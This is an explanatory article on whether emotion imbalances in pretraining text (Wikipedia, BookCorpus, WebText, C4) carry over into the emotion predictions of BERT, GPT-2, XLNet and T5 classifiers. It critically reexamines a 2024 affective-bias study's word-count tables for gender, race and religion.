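# Do emotion imbalances in pretraining text carry over into the emotion predictions of BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5?

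## What does it mean for an emotion imbalance to carry over from training text?

Emotion classifiers are programs that name the emotion in a piece of text. Many are built on language models, which are neural networks that learn word patterns from very large amounts of text. In *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models*, Kadan, Deepak and colleagues (2024) built four such classifiers and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they name. One pair was "He eventually wants to become a doctor" and "She eventually wants to become a doctor". Both sentences were classified as joy, but with a probability of 0.700 for "he" and 0.506 for "she".

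Both sentences express the same wish to become a doctor, in the same tone. If anything in the wording suggests joy, it is that wish. Yet changing one pronoun moved almost a fifth of the total probability from joy to anger, fear and sadness.

The gap may come from the text the language model learned from. Web pages, books and encyclopedias mention joy, anger, fear and sadness at different rates near words for men and words for women, and near words for different racial and religious groups. A model trained on such text could learn these differences and reproduce them in its predictions. The pair of doctor sentences is weak evidence for this, because Kadan and colleagues chose it as an illustration and a single gap of this size could be due to chance.

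### From text to four probabilities

Building a classifier of this kind takes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words in a very large body of text, which needs no labels because the hidden words are the answers. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the millions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right word slightly more probable next time. In fine-tuning, developers start from those parameters and continue training on labelled examples of one task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe both stages in *BERT* and estimate that repeating any of their fine-tuning runs takes at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors.

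Kadan and colleagues fine-tuned on data from SemEval-2018, a research competition on emotion in tweets. They had 10,030 texts, each labeled anger, fear, joy or sadness, and held back 1,464 of them for testing. This is far less text than the roughly 3.3 billion words BERT processed in pretraining. The BERT classifier has about 335 million parameters, of which only about 4,100 belong to the new layer that predicts the emotion label. Fine-tuning also adjusts the other parameters, but it starts from their pretrained values, which is the main reason to expect that something from the pretraining text might survive.

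The new layer produces one raw score for each emotion. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four. With invented scores:

| Emotion | Raw score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.58 |
| Fear | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Sadness | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
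| Anger | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The classifier predicts joy here, the emotion with the highest probability, with a prediction intensity of 0.58. The term "intensity" is a little misleading because it suggests strength of feeling, but the number measures how confident the classifier is in its label. An intensity of 0.506 does not mean that the woman in the sentence is less happy than the man.

Since the four probabilities must add up to 1, joy's can only fall if another rises. In the doctor pair, a drop of about 0.82 in joy's raw score, with the other three unchanged, would produce the whole gap. There is no "neutral" option, so a sentence with hardly any emotion still gets one of the four labels. In another of the study's pairs, "Men know how to drive" was labeled joy and "Women know how to drive" was labeled fear. The raw scores for such unemotional sentences may be close together, in which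 case a small change in the scores is enough to change the label.

### The four models

All four models use the transformer, a network design that represents each word using the words around it. Kadan and colleagues used a 24-layer version of each, so the classifiers were similar in size, with 335 to 360 million parameters. The models were trained with different methods and on different text.

Google introduced BERT in 2018. In pretraining, the model learns to predict 15% of the word pieces in a passage from the words on both sides. A mask symbol hides most of these pieces, but some stay visible or are replaced with a random word, because the mask never appears in later use. BERT also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. Its training text was BooksCorpus, with 800 million words, and English Wikipedia, with 2.5 billion.

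GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word from all the previous ones (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019), so it uses only the words to the left. Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019) built its training text, WebText, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three "karma" points on the site. WebText contains about 8 million documents, or 40 GB. It excludes all Wikipedia pages, so GPT-2 did not get BERT's largest source. OpenAI has released only a sample of WebText. It also warned early on, in a model card quoted by the software platform Hugging Face, that a model of this kind reproduces whatever biases its training material contains.

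XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, predicts words one after another as GPT-2 does, but in a shuffled order. The words keep their places in the sentence, but because the prediction order varies, each word gets context from both sides over many rounds. In *XLNet*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) added other collections to BERT's two sources, Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, which supply about 12% of XLNet's 32.9 billion word pieces. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies about 61%, and the rest comes from Giga5 and ClueWeb. A study that examines only Wikipedia and BooksCorpus therefore misses most of the text XLNet learned from.

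T5, also from Google, is pretrained by replacing short runs of words with placeholders and having the model restore the missing text, a method called span corruption (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). T5 normally handles every task as text in, text out, so it would classify a passage by writing the label as a word, but Kadan and colleagues gave it the same four-output layer as the other models. T5's main pretraining source is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, about 750 GB of text that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, filtered from the Common Crawl pages of April 2019. One of their filters dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), T5's pretraining mixed unlabelled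 text with supervised tasks, so an association in T5 might come from labelled examples that a count of C4 would miss.

The papers introducing these four models appeared between 2018 and 2020, and the models are small and old by 2026 standards. They remain useful for this question because outsiders can inspect at least part of the text each one learned from. Developers have also used them widely as classifiers, and Kadan and colleagues picked them partly for their record in emotion detection. Some of the same text has also been used to train newer models. Kadan and colleagues point out that 15% of the training data for LLaMA, a much larger model from Meta, came from C4 and 4.5% from Wikipedia.

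### The chain from text to prediction

Anoop, Gangan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models*, define affective bias as an unfair or biased association of emotion or sentiment with underrepresented groups, or an over-generalised belief about a group. Unfairness is a moral judgement that counting cannot settle, but researchers can measure whether an emotion is systematically associated with a social group, in a body of text or in a model's predictions. The association is systematic only if the difference between groups recurs in the same direction over many sentences. A model may predict a different emotion for one group, or the same emotion with a different intensity.

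For an imbalance to carry over, an association in the text, such as one between "he" and joy, has to pass into the pretrained model, then into the fine-tuned classifier, and finally into a prediction. In this example, the text would have to mention joy more often around "he" than around "she". A model that must fill the gap in "She was ___ when the letter came" makes fewer errors if it learns such regularities, so its internal representation of "he" would become more closely connected to words for joy than its representation of "she". That difference would then have to survive fine-tuning, when the model learns to name emotions. Only then would the classifier predict more joy for a sentence with "he" than for the same sentence with "she". The hypothesis that associations from pretraining survive in this way and shape the finished classifier is called bias transfer.

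A gap between two predictions can come from the pretraining text, as hypothesized, or equally from the fine-tuning data, and it looks the same either way. If tweets about women are labeled fear more often than tweets about men, the classifier can learn that link during fine-tuning, even if the pretraining text was perfectly balanced. This is a real possibility because Kadan and colleagues found imbalances in the SemEval tweets too, some of them larger than those in the pretraining text.

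The test sentences, or the measure that compares them, can also produce a gap. Anoop and colleagues mention a test that changes "My sister is pregnant" to "My brother is pregnant". The second sentence is nonsense, and a classifier may respond to the odd wording rather than to anything about brothers. A subtler case might be "My queer friend made me feel alarmed", for which the probability of fear was 0.940, against 0.694 with "man" in place of "queer". The gap may reflect hostility towards queer people in the training text, or it may reflect the older sense of "queer", "strange", which fits with alarm. The prediction alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

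An emotion imbalance in the predictions may differ in size from the imbalance in the pretraining text that caused it. Anoop and colleagues note that learning can amplify an imbalance during pretraining or fine-tuning, so a slight imbalance in the text could become a large one in the predictions. Fine-tuning could also remove the imbalance.

### Where the question came from

Researchers counted words near gender terms before anyone did so for emotions. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) reports such counts for the training text of ELMo, an earlier language model. Male pronouns were three times as frequent as female ones, and they also appeared more often alongside occupations, including stereotypically female ones. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, extended the method to text used to train BERT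 and GPT-2. They found 16.3 million sentences with a male pronoun and 4.8 million with a female one in Wikipedia. The gap was far smaller in BooksCorpus, with 18.7 million and 13.5 million, perhaps because fiction mentions women and men more equally.

Tan and Celis also tested the models for stereotyped associations, and the results did not closely match the imbalance in the text. All the text they examined contained more male pronouns than female ones, yet in one version of BERT only 12% of the gender tests gave a significant stereotyped result, compared with 58% of the race tests. An imbalance in how often a group appears differs from an imbalance in what the text associates with that group.

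This line of research first took up emotions in a 2022 survey by Anoop and colleagues. All four authors later worked on the 2024 study (Anoop K. and Anoop Kadan are the same person). They reviewed more than 100 papers on bias in language models and found that most of the work on affect dealt with gender and with plain positive or negative sentiment. Little of it covered anger, fear or religion. In the doctoral thesis *Textual Affect* (2023), which includes the 2024 study as a chapter, Kadan writes that discussions with Rosalind Picard, a pioneer of computing with emotions, and two of her students at MIT motivated the start of this research.

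The study first appeared in January 2023 as a preprint, *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* It uses the counting method of Tan and Celis but replaces occupations with emotion words and adds race and religion. It then tests classifiers built on models pretrained on text from the same sources. Kadan and colleagues did not test the pretrained models before fine-tuning, and they did not change the training text to see whether the predictions would also change. Comparing the four models cannot isolate the effect of the text either, because they differ in both training text and learning method.

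The preprint's title is bolder than its conclusions. Where the predictions are imbalanced in the same direction as the text, Kadan and colleagues write only that this is "hinting at the propagation of affect imbalance in data", and they leave causal analysis to future work.

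## How are emotions distributed across groups in the training text?

Kadan and colleagues counted words to check whether the training text contained an emotion imbalance between groups. They listed emotion terms and group terms, then used a program to search the text for sentences with at least one of each.

The emotion list has 735 terms: 162 for anger, 143 for fear, 222 for joy and 208 for sadness. Kadan and colleagues started from psychologist W. Gerrod Parrott's classification of emotions and two earlier studies of bias in emotion and sentiment classifiers, then added inflected forms, such as "scared" and "scares" for "scare".

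There are 507 gender terms (199 male, 211 female and 97 non-binary), 167 race terms (85 European American and 82 African American) and 332 religion terms (99 Christian, 122 Muslim and 111 Jewish). Many are words associated with a group rather than names for it. In the lists printed with Kadan and colleagues' preprint, "husband" counts as male, "church" as Christian and "mosque" as Muslim, and the race lists consist mostly of first names such as "Emily" and "Jamal". Most of the terms come from earlier research on bias. That research had no non-binary terms, so Kadan and colleagues compiled those by hand and asked an expert in gender studies to check them.

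### From sentences to shares

For each sentence, the program first looks for a term from one emotion's list. If it finds one, it adds one to the total for that emotion and looks for a group term in the same sentence. If it finds that too, it adds one to the count for that emotion and that group. It does this for every emotion and every group. These four invented sentences use terms from the lists:

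- The husband was furious with his sister.
- His brother was nervous but glad.
- The wife was happy.
- The husband opened the letter.

In the first sentence, "furious" is an anger term, "husband" and "his" are male terms, and "sister" is a female term. The sentence adds one to the anger counts for both men and women, although only the husband is angry. The second male term makes no difference, because the program stops at the first match. The second sentence has a fear term ("nervous") and a joy term ("glad"), so it adds one to the fear and joy counts for men. The third adds one to the joy count for women. The fourth has no emotion term, so it adds nothing.

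| Emotion | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1 (33.3%) | 1 (50%) |
| Fear | 1 (33.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| Joy | 1 (33.3%) | 1 (50%) |
| Sadness | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 3 (100%) | 2 (100%) |

Each percentage is a co-occurrence share, which is a group's count for one emotion divided by its total count for all four emotions. Every column therefore adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, and an emotion's share also depends on the counts for the other three. In this example, men and women each have one joy sentence, but joy has a larger share for women because men also have a fear sentence.

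The shares also don't show how often the text mentions a group. If the text had ten times as many sentences about women, in the same mix, the female column would still be 50 and 50. *Unmasking the Mask* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) counted words in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, which together contain about 3 billion words and word pieces. "Christian" appeared 298,823 times, "jewish" 190,599 times and "muslim" 98,526 times. "American", which is on the European American list, appeared 1,477,133 times, and "african" 278,533 times. A model therefore has far fewer examples for learning what goes with "muslim" than with "christian", or with "african" than with "american".

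The emotion shares also leave out sentences without an emotion term. Tan and Celis, whose method Kadan and colleagues adapted, kept the equivalent sentences in their counts. They reported, for example, that 0.51% of the BooksCorpus sentences with a male pronoun also contained a stereotypically male occupation, and that 99.25% contained no stereotyped occupation. Such percentages measure how common a link is. The emotion shares measure only how emotions are distributed among the sentences that contain an emotion term, so they cannot show whether emotion comes up more often around women than around men.

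The procedure as published also contains a mistake. The program sets a marker when it finds an emotion term, but the printed steps never clear the marker before the next sentence. Taken literally, these steps would count almost every later sentence with a group term toward all four emotions, and every share would be near 25%. The published shares are far less uniform, so the program that Kadan and colleagues ran presumably did clear the marker.

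### The five bodies of text

Kadan and colleagues applied the procedure to four sources of pretraining text and to the SemEval tweets used for fine-tuning. The last four columns of this table give the number of sentences with a term for each emotion, including sentences that mention no group.

| Text | Used for | Size | Sentences | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEn | BERT, XLNet | 19.8 GB | 95,917,189 | 533,111 | 745,221 | 2,479,326 | 1,802,466 |
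| BookCorpus | BERT, XLNet | 6.19 GB | 91,025,872 | 1,049,407 | 1,647,267 | 3,143,907 | 1,400,423 |
| WebText-250 | GPT-2 | 620 MB | 5,314,965 | 50,207 | 85,325 | 220,354 | 88,749 |
| C4-Val | T5 | 731 MB | 4,959,563 | 33,182 | 66,239 | 394,413 | 69,686 |
| SemEval-2018 | Fine-tuning all four | 925 KB | 10,030 | 984 | 1,472 | 1,579 | 1,131 |

Each of the four pretraining sources only approximates the text a model learned from. WikiEn is a copy of English Wikipedia from June 2022, four years after BERT appeared. The creators of BookCorpus no longer distribute it, so Kadan and colleagues used an open version from Hugging Face. WebText-250 is OpenAI's released sample of 250,000 documents. C4-Val is a small part of C4, used because the main part, with almost 365 million documents, was too large to process.

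WebText-250 comes from WebText's test set, and C4-Val is C4's validation set. Developers normally keep such sets out of training, so GPT-2 and T5 probably never learned from the sentences counted here. This matters little if the samples resemble the rest of their sources, as samples of about five million sentences likely do. The counts are less representative of XLNet's training text because they miss most of it. Kadan and colleagues left out Giga5 and ClueWeb because they are not openly available, and Common Crawl because much of it is unintelligible. Kadan adds in the thesis that the results may differ for other text and other kinds of groups.

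### Joy is the most common emotion and anger the rarest

Joy is the most common emotion in all five texts, and anger is the least common. Joy's share is largest in C4-Val, at 70% of the emotion counts, compared with 50% in WebText-250, 45% in WikiEn, 43% in BookCorpus and 31% in the tweets. Kadan and colleagues suggest that people tend to express positive emotions online. The word list may also contribute to joy's high counts, since it has the most terms for joy, including everyday words such as "great".

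In the emotion labels, 3,030 tweets are labelled fear, 2,477 anger, 2,327 sadness and 2,196 joy. Joy is the rarest of the four emotions by label but the most common by word count, so the word counts do not show how much joy a text expresses compared with fear or anger. They are better suited to comparing the same emotion across texts or groups, because the same word list is used for each.

Recent work supports this more limited use. In *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025) used word lists to annotate more than 400 million pieces of text from tweets, Reddit, blogs, books and AI systems. They write that word lists are less accurate than neural models for single sentences but good enough for comparing large bodies of text. As evidence, they cite Teodorescu and Mohammad (2023), who used word lists to track the emotional tone of social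 media posts over time and found correlations above 0.9 with the true changes. However, this result concerns overall tone, which word lists can measure accurately without showing which person or group in a sentence the emotion belongs to.

Emotion terms are also much more common in some texts than in others. At most 6% of WikiEn sentences contain one, compared with at most 8% in BookCorpus, 11% in C4-Val and 52% in the tweets. These are upper limits because a sentence with terms for two emotions counts twice. Wahle and colleagues likewise found emotion words to be most frequent on Twitter, where joy words make up about 1.4% of the text. They found that AI-generated text rarely contains explicit emotion words.

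### Religion has the largest gaps

This table gives the co-occurrence shares in percent. The four figures for each group within one text should add up to 100.

| Text | Emotion | Christian | Muslim | Jewish | European American | African American | Male | Female | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEn | Anger | 8.55 | 11.69 | 13.93 | 10.44 | 10.68 | 12.12 | 13.41 | 14.25 |
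| | Fear | 9.81 | 17.03 | 16.05 | 14.73 | 14.62 | 12.61 | 15.09 | 21.01 |
| | Joy | 51.94 | 36.47 | 41.93 | 45.46 | 45.31 | 40.81 | 40.81 | 39.18 |
| | Sadness | 29.70 | 34.81 | 28.09 | 29.37 | 29.38 | 34.46 | 30.70 | 25.56 |
| BookCorpus | Anger | 12.20 | 13.74 | 18.64 | 15.09 | 17.06 | 17.61 | 16.15 | 19.02 |
| | Fear | 14.65 | 21.42 | 16.44 | 23.09 | 23.52 | 22.03 | 24.00 | 25.05 |
| | Joy | 51.12 | 44.53 | 40.77 | 44.01 | 41.07 | 41.09 | 40.01 | 38.40 |
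| | Sadness | 22.03 | 20.30 | 24.14 | 18.11 | 18.55 | 19.76 | 19.84 | 21.02 |
| WebText-250 | Anger | 12.86 | 15.05 | 19.55 | 15.05 | 16.53 | 14.13 | 14.24 | 11.46 |
| | Fear | 16.66 | 36.00 | 28.39 | 21.11 | 21.02 | 19.56 | 21.80 | 23.02 |
| | Joy | 47.54 | 25.06 | 27.53 | 43.69 | 42.44 | 44.25 | 40.01 | 42.79 |
| | Sadness | 22.94 | 24.09 | 24.52 | 20.75 | 20.51 | 24.05 | 25.25 | 20.83 |
| C4-Val | Anger | 6.22 | 11.19 | 13.49 | 7.06 | 7.71 | 9.32 | 9.08 | 6.02 |
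| | Fear | 9.33 | 23.09 | 19.70 | 13.56 | 13.46 | 13.95 | 13.79 | 16.87 |
| | Joy | 68.05 | 44.28 | 45.75 | 63.49 | 63.95 | 57.76 | 61.28 | 55.42 |
| | Sadness | 16.40 | 21.44 | 21.05 | 15.89 | 14.88 | 18.96 | 16.95 | 21.69 |
| SemEval-2018 | Anger | 15.79 | 15.06 | 0 | 22.55 | 52.17 | 22.36 | 24.56 | – |
| | Fear | 36.84 | 62.16 | 75.00 | 31.37 | 10.87 | 25.36 | 26.06 | – |
| | Joy | 27.02 | 12.16 | 25.00 | 34.31 | 13.04 | 33.53 | 30.83 | – |
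| | Sadness | 21.05 | 10.81 | 0 | 11.76 | 23.91 | 17.75 | 19.05 | – |

Each set of four percentages should total 100, but 15 of the 39 sets miss by more than the 0.02 that rounding can explain. The lowest total (98.10, in WebText-250) and the highest (103.49, in BookCorpus) are both for non-binary terms. At least one figure in each of these 15 sets must be wrong, and the preprint, the thesis and the journal article all print the same numbers. The errors make small gaps between men and women, or between the two racial groups, hard to trust. They hardly affect the results for religion, where the gaps are much larger and no total in the pretraining text is off by more than 0.20.

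In C4-Val, joy's share is 68.05% for Christian terms and 44.28% for Muslim terms. Joy sentences outnumber fear sentences by about seven to one for Christian terms and about two to one for Muslim terms. In WebText-250, fear's share is 36.00% for Muslim terms and 16.66% for Christian terms. Across the pretraining text, fear is more common than joy only for Muslim and Jewish terms in WebText-250.

In all four pretraining texts, joy has its highest share for Christian terms, fear for Muslim terms and anger for Jewish terms. This pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one source, because it appears in an encyclopedia, books and two collections of web pages. However, all four counts use the same lists of terms, so a fault in a list would affect every count. One possible fault is that the Muslim list includes "Taliban" and the Jewish list includes "Auschwitz".

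In C4-Val and WebText-250, joy's share of emotion counts is close to the overall share for Christian terms but well below it for Muslim and Jewish terms. Joy makes up 70% of all emotion counts in C4-Val and 68% of those for Christian terms, while its shares for Muslim and Jewish terms are about 25 points below the overall share. In WebText-250, joy makes up 50% of counts overall, 48% for Christian terms, 28% for Jewish terms and 25% for Muslim terms. In BookCorpus, Christian terms differ more from the overall share, with 51% joy against 43% overall and 45% for Muslim terms. In WikiEn, the Christian share is above the overall share and the Muslim share is below it by a similar amount. If GPT-2 and T5 learned from these patterns, they would mainly have learned to connect Muslim and Jewish terms with less joy, rather than Christian terms with more.

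### Gender and race

The gaps between men and women in the pretraining text are much smaller, at most 4.24 points, and do not all go in the same direction. Kadan and colleagues conclude that negative emotions occur mostly with non-binary terms, followed by female terms, and that joy occurs mostly with male terms. In their table, only BookCorpus and WebText-250 fit this description. Joy has a larger share for women (61.28%) than for men (57.76%) in C4-Val, and the two shares are identical in WikiEn.

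The results for negative emotions are just as mixed. Anger has a larger share for men than for women in BookCorpus (17.61% vs. 16.15%) and a slightly larger share in C4-Val. In WikiEn, sadness has its largest share for men and its smallest for non-binary terms, the reverse of the stated pattern. Fear shows the most consistent result, with its highest share for non-binary terms in all four pretraining texts, although many of those terms are rare.

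The pretraining text contains little racial imbalance that could carry over to the models. In WikiEn, anger's share is 10.44% for European American terms and 10.68% for African American terms, and the other three emotions differ by even less. The largest racial gap in any of the four texts is 2.94 points, for joy in BookCorpus. Anger's share is slightly higher for African American terms in every text, by 0.24 to 1.97 points. Kadan and colleagues also describe sadness as mostly African American and joy as mostly European American, but both patterns are reversed in C4-Val.

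The tweets used for fine-tuning look very different. Anger's share is 52.17% for African American terms and 22.55% for European American terms, while joy's is 13.04% and 34.31%, respectively. The African American figures may rest on only a few dozen tweets, so they are a poor guide to Twitter in general, but all four classifiers learned to label emotions from these tweets. If a classifier predicts more anger for African American names, the fine-tuning data seem a more likely cause than the pretraining text.

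The source of a religious bias is harder to identify because the tweets are skewed in the same direction as the pretraining text. In the tweets, fear has a share of 62.16% for Muslim terms and 36.84% for Christian terms, while joy has 12.16% and 27.02%. A classifier that predicts more fear for Muslims could have learned this from either the pretraining text or the tweets. For T5, joy and gender offer a better test, because joy is associated more with women in C4-Val but slightly more with men in the tweets (33.53% to 30.83%). If the T5 classifier predicted more joy for women, the tweets would not easily explain it.

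## Do the word counts show how each group is written about?

The co-occurrence shares depend on which words Kadan and colleagues listed as emotion terms and group terms. The full lists in Kadan's thesis include many words with a second meaning and some that are barely related to the group. The counting errors these words cause do little harm if they affect every group equally, but if they affect only one group, they can make it look different from the others even when the text describes them alike.

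### Emotion terms with other meanings

The program matches single words, so it counts "in spite of" as anger because "spite" is on the anger list, and "a terrific husband" as fear because "terrific" is on the fear list, although it nearly always means "excellent". The joy list includes "great" and "greater", so "Great Britain" and "a greater number" count as joy. It also includes "content" and "contents", which on a web page usually mean the material on the page. This may help explain why joy is especially common in C4-Val.

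The sadness list includes "defeated", "suffered", "rejected" and "guilty", which Wikipedia articles use to describe battles, injuries, elections and trials. Sadness makes up 32% of the emotion counts in WikiEn, compared with 20% in WebText-250, 19% in BookCorpus and 12% in C4-Val, but Wikipedia is probably not that much sadder than novels. "He defeated the champion in the final" adds one to the sadness count for men, even though it describes a victory. If Wikipedia's articles on sport and war are mostly about men, this could explain why sadness has a larger share for men than for women in WikiEn.

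The lists leave out some obvious words, such as "afraid" for fear and "mourn" and "cry" for sadness. They also include forms that hardly anyone writes, such as "furiousser" and "anxiousliest", probably because Kadan and colleagues used an automated tool to add inflections. The number of terms on a list is therefore a poor guide to how many sentences it can match.

Counting words within a sentence also ignores negation, so "The wife was not happy" counts as joy. The counts don't show who feels the emotion either. "Muslims fear an attack on the mosque" and "Some voters fear Muslims" each add one to fear for Muslim terms, but Muslims are the ones afraid only in the first. "Hatred of Jews" adds one to anger for Jewish terms, although Jews are the target.

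### When errors cancel out

The counts can still show which group has the larger share of joy if the errors are the same for every group. Suppose joy makes up 60 of 100 emotion counts for one group and 40 of 100 for another, and "great" adds 50 false joy counts to each. The shares become 110 of 150 (73%) and 90 of 150 (60%). The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, but the same group is still ahead.

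The result is different if the errors affect only one group. Suppose joy makes up 40 of 100 counts for each group, and one group's list includes names that add another 50 fear counts. Joy's share for that group falls to 40 of 150 (27%), while the other group's stays at 40%. The two groups still have the same number of joyful sentences about them, but their joy shares now differ by 13 points.

The emotion terms are the same for every group, so most of their errors are probably closer to the first case. The group terms differ by design, and some of them bring in a particular emotion along with the group:

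| List | Terms | What they often refer to | Likely effect on the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | taliban, isis, qaeda, laden | Armed groups and a leader | More fear |
| Muslim | al, bin, mu | "et al.", a rubbish bin, a Greek letter | Closer to the average for the text |
| Jewish | holocaust, auschwitz | Genocide | More sadness and fear |
| Jewish | israel, likud, zionist | Politics and war | More anger and fear |
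| Christian | christmas, santa, carols | A holiday | More joy |
| Christian | carolina, jim, st | Places, people, streets | Closer to the average for the text |
| Non-binary | castrated | An injury or a punishment | More fear and sadness |
| Non-binary | posturing, mincing | Threats, "mincing words" | More anger and fear |

The effects in the last column are guesses based on how people normally use the words, because Kadan and colleagues published totals for whole lists, not for single terms.

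### Muslim terms and fear

The fear list includes "terror" and "threat". A news report that mentions the Taliban and a terror attack in the same sentence therefore adds one to fear for Muslim terms, even if it mentions no other Muslims. The Christian list has no comparable armed group. If such reports matter, the excess of fear should be largest in text with a lot of news and smallest in fiction, which is roughly what the counts show:

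| Text | Fear's share of all emotion counts | Fear's share for Muslim terms |
|---|---|---|
| WikiEn | 13.4% | 17.0% |
| BookCorpus | 22.7% | 21.4% |
| WebText-250 | 19.2% | 36.0% |
| C4-Val | 11.8% | 23.1% |

In both collections of web pages, fear's share is almost twice as high for Muslim terms as overall. In BookCorpus, the share for Muslim terms is slightly below the overall share, though still higher than for Christian or Jewish terms. News about armed groups could explain this pattern by raising the fear counts, but so could web pages being more hostile to Muslims in general. The totals are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

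Even if all the extra fear counts for Muslim terms came from text about armed groups, about two thirds of the gap in joy between Muslim and Christian terms would remain without them. In C4-Val, lowering the Muslim fear share to the Christian one (9.33%) would mean removing about 15 of every 100 emotion counts for Muslim terms. Joy's share would then rise from 44% to 52%, still 16 points below its share for Christian terms. The same calculation for WebText-250 leaves 15 points of the original 22-point gap.

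Part of what remains may come from other terms. Place names such as "afghanistan" and "kabul" probably bring in war reporting, with its anger and sadness, and "christmas" brings in joy on the Christian side. The Jewish list is more mixed, with "hanukkah", "purim" and "klezmer" as well as "auschwitz". It also contains "vesicle", a term from biology, and "sleepaway", as in summer camp.

A second defence of the counts is that a language model also learns from words that appear together. A sentence about the Taliban may be unfair evidence of how people write about Muslims, but the model still learned from it. That is true, but a model learns about each word largely from the sentences that contain it. Reports about the Taliban mainly shape its representation of "Taliban" and affect "Muslim" less directly. The test sentences use "Muslim", as in "Tasha fell in love with the Muslim man's looks",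 so a count for that word alone would be more useful for predicting what a model will do with them than a total for 122 terms.

### Race and gender terms

For race, the word lists are more likely to hide a difference than to create one. The African American list includes "African", and the European American list includes "american". Because the printed procedure compares one word at a time, a sentence with "African American" written as two words counts once toward each group. "American" can also refer to Americans of any race. Such sentences make the two groups' shares more similar.

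Ordinary words have the same effect. The European American list includes "white" and "euro", so it also matches mentions of white walls and the European currency. The African American list includes "black", as well as "asia", "diamond" and "precious", which are there because they are also first names. If many of the matches have nothing to do with race, the figures for both groups will move towards the average for the text. In WikiEn, joy's share is about 45% for both racial groups and for the text as a whole. This similarity may mean that Wikipedia treats the groups alike, or only that the lists distinguish them poorly.

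The lists for men and women also contain odd choices. "Author", "manager" and "poet" count as male, while "groom", "nephew" and "fiance" are on both lists. These choices matter less because "he", "his", "she" and "her" are so common that they probably account for most of the matches. Pronouns have no emotional meaning of their own, so the gender counts are likely the fairest of the three sets.

The non-binary list is the weakest. It includes "intersex" but lacks the obvious terms "non-binary", "queer" and "transgender". It also includes "gaited", which describes horses, "monoclinous", which describes flowers with both male and female organs, and insults such as "sissified" and "limpwristed". Because the high shares of fear for this list reflect these particular words, they are hardly evidence of how non-binary people are written about.

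Kadan and colleagues tested their classifiers on sentences such as "My non-binary friend made me feel alarmed" and a version with "queer". The word counts included neither "non-binary" nor "queer", so they don't show which emotions the training text associates with those words and can't be compared with the predictions for these sentences.

### How few sentences some shares rest on

Kadan and colleagues published the shares for each group as percentages, without the underlying counts. Very small counts can still be worked out, because only certain percentages are possible with a small total. In the tweets used for fine-tuning, the shares for African American terms are 52.17%, 10.87%, 13.04% and 23.91%, which correspond to 24, 5, 6 and 11 out of 46.

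The same method works for several other groups. This table gives the smallest counts that fit:

| Text and group | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, African American | 24 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 46 |
| Tweets, European American | 23 | 32 | 35 | 12 | 102 |
| Tweets, Muslim | 11 | 46 | 9 | 8 | 74 |
| Tweets, Christian | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Tweets, Jewish | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
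| C4-Val, non-binary | 5 | 14 | 46 | 18 | 83 |

These counts are inferred, and any multiple of them would give the same percentages. The African American total could be 92, for example, with counts of 48, 10, 12 and 22, but this is less likely than the smaller total because all four counts would have to be even. Multiples are more plausible for the Jewish terms, because 75% and 25% fit many totals.

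Two of the figures also need correcting. The published share of anger for Muslim terms is 15.06%, but 11 of 74 is 14.86%. The published share of joy for Christian terms is 27.02%, but 5 of 19 is 26.32%. Both are probably misprints, because each group's published shares add up to more than 100% and the corrected figure removes the excess.

If the counts are this small, the 75% share of fear for Jewish terms comes from only three matches, and we can't conclude anything from it. Fear accounts for 46 of 74 matches for Muslim terms and 7 of 19 for Christian terms. A simple significance test suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, so it is weak evidence too.

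The racial gap in anger is more reliable, since chance would produce a difference as large as 24 of 46 against 23 of 102 less than one time in a thousand. It's less clear how much a classifier could learn from it. The 46 matches come from a list of 82 terms, and a common word like "black" probably accounts for many of them. That leaves few for names such as "Jamal" or "Keisha", and most names may not occur at all. The tweets might teach a classifier to connect "black" with anger, but they are a less convincing explanation for a bias against African American first names.

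The word counts also miss the many tweets without an emotion term, even though the classifiers learned from the emotion labels of those tweets too. Counting the tweets that mention each group under each emotion label would better measure what the classifiers could have learned from fine-tuning.

C4-Val has 83 matches for non-binary terms, so one more sentence could change an emotion's share by about a percentage point. Fear accounts for 14 of the matches. At the rate for male terms, it would account for 11 or 12, so the apparent link between non-binary terms and fear in this text may be due to two or three sentences.

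The small counts are further evidence that the uncleared marker is a mistake only in the published description of the procedure, since a program with that mistake could hardly produce counts as low as 5 for anger and 46 for joy. The code linked from Kadan and colleagues' project page would settle this.

### Other surveys of web text

The counts cover only samples of the text used to train GPT-2 and T5, and they omit three of XLNet's five sources. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) have since shown in *What's In My Big Data?* that whole collections can be counted. They built tools for counting and searching, and ran them on ten collections of training text, more than 35 terabytes in total, using a single machine with 224 processors. The ten include all of C4 and OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text.

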